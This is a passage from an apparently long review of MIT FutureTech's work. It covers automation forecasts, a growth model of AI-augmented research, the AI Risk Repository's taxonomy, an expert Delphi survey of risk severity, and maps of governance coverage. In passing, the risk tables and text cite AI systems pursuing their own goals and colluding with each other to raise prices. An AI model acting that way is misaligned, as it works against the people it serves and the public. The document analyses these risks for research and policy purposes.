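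METR's time horizon trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

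The difference in slopes is harder to explain. Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, and the slope barely changed. Poor guesses about task length could flatten a curve, but the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They favour the explanation that METR's tasks are mostly software problems with definite answers, while office work is more varied. But subject matter alone can't explain the gap, because computing and mathematical jobs in their survey have a slope of −0.29, close to the average.

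The remaining possible explanations are the form of the tasks and the way people judged them. Each example in the survey was about 150 words long and contained all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. Real projects that take days usually involve finding information, using files and talking to colleagues. Days of work are also hard to check by reading a page or two, so a rater may accept a polished answer that would fail in practice. Such mistakes would be most common on long tasks and would make the curve look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should have the opposite effect, by hurting models most on long tasks. They also note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, but neither point rules out errors that the raters missed.

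The projections cover only the 63% of tasks in the O\*NET database on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The excluded tasks are mostly physical work. The projections describe what models can do, but firms would still have to pay to connect those models to their data and systems. Even if a model succeeds 90% of the time, a firm that can't tell which answers are wrong may not be able to replace anyone, because someone would still have to check them all.

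The dates projected by Mertens and colleagues are better read as a continuation of the 2024–2025 trend than as the fastest plausible case. They call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow, but progress may have sped up. The newest models in their survey date from August 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. The flat curve may still be right for short written work.

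### From automated research to economic growth

The automation studies take the economy as given, whereas *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) examines how AI might change economic growth by changing how scientists work. The paper acknowledges financial support from Open Philanthropy. It was later published in *Research Policy*, according to the reference list of *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026).

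Their argument starts from the difference between scientists and computers. The number of scientists grows roughly with the population, but a richer economy can keep buying more computers. If research comes to depend more on computing, new ideas make the economy richer, which pays for more computing and so for more ideas. In their model, the long-run growth rate of ideas is:

growth = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

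Here n is population growth, and β, γ and θ measure how strongly new ideas depend on capital, researchers and existing ideas. In one illustration, where γ is 0.4 and θ is 0.5, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles the growth rate from n to 2n.

A study of 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 estimated how much deep learning depends on capital. It concluded that deep learning research would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US science and engineering. If deep learning spread throughout research, the study estimated, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

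That is a large effect, but the estimate comes from two image-recognition tasks, and computing may not produce discoveries as easily in other sciences. Besiroglu and colleagues also assume that β + θ is less than 1, which prevents growth from accelerating without limit. Their model therefore can't show whether AI would cause the explosive growth that worries many people concerned about existential risk. It does describe how AI could raise growth permanently without replacing scientists.

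### Citations by government

Slattery defended the grants by pointing out that the 2024 *Economic Report of the President* cited the group's findings, but he did not say which ones. MIT FutureTech reports that the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence also cited its research in policy recommendations, but does not say which research or which recommendations. Without those details, the citations show that officials knew of the group's work, but not that a particular finding influenced policy.

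Both government reports date from 2024, too early to draw on the partial automation or "rising tides" papers. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy says Thompson has also been invited to brief congressional staff, the Federal Reserve and the Pentagon, but it does not mention any resulting decisions.

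## The AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of the risks that researchers, companies and governments have attributed to AI. Its 1,725 entries come from 74 frameworks, which are published documents that list or classify such risks. FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain it as part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Unlike FutureTech's studies of computing and automation, it collects other people's claims without testing them.

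The project began as a response to confusion over terms. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. They wanted a common set of categories so that people could compare frameworks.

According to the paper's acknowledgements, Open Philanthropy, listed under its new name, funded the work but had no role in the design, analysis or reporting. The acknowledgements don't specify the grant or the amount. A risk catalogue was not among the three projects named in 2020, and the team didn't register its plan for one until April 2024, so the money presumably came from the broader grants of 2022 and 2023.

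### How the team compiled it

The team searched an academic index and seven preprint sites for documents about AI risks and frameworks, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers then screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after meeting several conditions, including 50 irrelevant records in a row. By then they had screened 7,945 records, and they excluded the other 9,343 unread.

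The reviewers had chosen four key papers to check that this worked. When they were ready to stop, one of the four was still several thousand places down the list. They switched to a different machine learning model, which ranked the missing paper in its first two records. This result is more reassuring about that paper than about any relevant documents the reviewers didn't already know.

The team assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested another 122, of which the team kept 31, for a total of 74. Only 21 of these came from the database search. The rest came from citations and recommendations, so the repository's contents depend a good deal on whom the team consulted. The team also excluded non-English documents and, generally, those about a single industry or kind of risk.

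The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. Version 4, in December 2025, brought the total to its present size. The journal *Patterns* published the paper in 2026.

### Sorting each risk twice

Slattery and colleagues classified the entries by cause and again by type of harm. For each classification they took an existing scheme, tried to fit the entries into it and revised it until they could. The classification by cause began as Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of ways that AI could become dangerous. It now has three parts:

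- **Entity:** whether a person or an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing some goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after deployment, when people start using the system.

Each part also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

The team based its classification by harm on a 2022 scheme for language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. That scheme had six areas, but many entries about failures of AI systems themselves fit none of them, so the team added a seventh. The resulting seven domains are divided into 24 subdomains.

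| Domain | Example | Share of entries | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | worse results for some groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | leaks of personal data | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | false answers | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | cyberattacks and weapons | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | overreliance on AI | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | job losses | 19% | 77% |
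| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals | 26% | 78% |

Suppose someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The cause is human, intentional and after deployment, the most common combination in the database, at 18% of entries. The harm could fit under misinformation or misuse, but coders had to choose one for each entry. Since the misinformation category for false content covers falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, this risk goes under misuse, in the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. If a chatbot made up the same story by mistake, the cause would be AI, unintentional and after deployment, and the risk would go under misinformation.

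The coders followed each source's own description and did not judge whether it was right. They left about 13% of entries out of the domain classification because those entries were too vague or did not describe a risk. The sources often disagree about causes. Of the entries on AI concentrating power in a few hands, 35% treat this as intentional, 33% as unintentional, and the rest as neither or unclear. One person coded each entry, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

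### What the counts measure

The typical framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers them all. Only two frameworks (3%) discuss AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could suffer or deserve rights. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the repository paper, was first author on one of them. Five frameworks (7%) cover multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, for example by colluding to raise prices. A company that relied on a single framework could easily miss such risks, so the repository is useful as a checklist.

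The number of entries for a risk shows how often documents have described it, not how likely or harmful it is. Each document that repeats a warning adds another entry, although the danger is no greater. Three of the 74 frameworks are closely related papers by Weidinger's group, and two of those cover the same 13 subdomains. A single framework can also add separate entries for a broad category, such as "privacy risks", and for the narrower risks within it.

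Frameworks that divide risks finely therefore count for more. Going by the approximate figures in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the original 43 frameworks supplied about 18 entries each, while nine added in April 2025 supplied about 67 each. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of entries, three times the share of "competitive dynamics", the danger that developers or countries racing each other will release unsafe systems. But only 7% of frameworks mention multi-agent risks, while 21% mention competitive dynamics. This is probably partly because one of the five documents that mention multi-agent risks covers nothing else. The share of frameworks is a better measure of attention than the share of entries, but neither measures the size of a risk.

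Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are. They are less careful when they suggest that regulators address the roughly 38% of risks that sources attribute to people with training requirements, and the 42% attributed to AI with technical standards. A regulator can't use those percentages to decide how much effort either problem deserves.

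### Asking experts which risks matter most

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

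For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who gave 10 points to each of the two lowest levels, 30 to each of the next two and 20 to the highest would be predicting an average severity of 3.4 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps.

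| Five most severe risks | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no new safeguards are adopted. With safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Competitive dynamics ties for the highest severity but makes up only 1% of the repository's entries, so ranking risks by their number of entries would be misleading.

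The order within the top five means little, because only 0.05 separates first from fifth. The probabilities need even more caution. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths, so a 20% chance of "catastrophe" is not a 20% chance of mass death. The experts were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, though for far worse catastrophes. Each expert also had to imagine what "pragmatic" safeguards would be, so the second set of figures does not measure the effect of any particular policy.

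The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, so experts struggled to rate AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues warn against taking its low score as a sign that it is unimportant.

The experts also judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. They put most of the responsibility for acting on governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, and on the developers of general-purpose models. Information, finance and national security seemed the most exposed industries.

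Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. The funding statement does not mention Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy paid for the work that produced the study's 24 categories.

### Comparing the risks with government policy

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used the same categories to check which risks governments are addressing. For *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to classify more than 950 laws, standards and similar documents from CSET's archive. By April 2026 the map covered over 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

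The team classified the documents using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it chose after comparing several models with human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions on its *AI Governance Map* page that most of the documents are American and that a systematic check of the results is unfinished. It also found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document merely uses the language of governance.

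*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) combines the map with the Delphi results. The paper covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never became law. Nearly half mention security weaknesses in AI systems, but only 22% of those describe measures against them in any detail. Nine documents mention multi-agent risks, one of them in detail, and none mentions AI welfare.

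To find neglected industries, Hung and colleagues calculated a gap for each industry and risk:

gap = (experts' vulnerability rating − 1) / 4 − share of documents on the risk that mention the industry

Ratings run from 1 to 5, so the first term runs from 0 to 1. Of the documents on fraud and scams, 20% mention finance. With a rating of 5, finance's gap for fraud is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Hung and colleagues combined the gaps across all 24 risks. In a second version that also accounted for how detailed the documents were, finance and health care had the largest gaps.

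The formula compares two unlike quantities, since an industry rated 5 would have no gap only if every document on the risk mentioned that industry. Hung and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank industries, not to measure how much regulation is missing. Even the ranking may mislead, because CSET's archive usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. Banks and hospitals are already subject to many such laws, so they may have less need for AI-specific rules. The result is a reason to examine those older laws, but it doesn't show that they fall short.

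The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs two smaller projects that use the same approach. Its incident tracker classifies reported harms from AI by cause, type and severity. The tracker could eventually show which of the predicted risks are occurring, although it can't include incidents that nobody reports. The initiative's mitigation map catalogues possible safeguards, but a safeguard's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

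### Use outside MIT

The clearest outside use of the repository is in software and research. *GAF-Guard* (2025), a paper on automated risk management for language models, describes an open-source library called Risk Atlas Nexus that includes content from the repository. Developers can use the library to identify the risks of a planned AI system and find tests for them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) draws on the repository for a new classification of risks from the digital identities of AI systems, and notes that this subject is not one of the repository's main domains. Outside researchers at CSET also worked with the repository's categories for the governance map.

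Other mentions are citations or press coverage, which are weaker evidence. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists the repository in its references, and press coverage of the launch included FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*.

Slattery and colleagues recommend the repository to companies as a checklist for design reviews, to auditors as a structure for their tests and to regulators as a way to make vague terms like "high-risk" more specific. There appears to be no public example of a government, standards body or company basing a particular decision on it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it works with governments and companies and is collecting accounts from users, so unpublished examples may exist.
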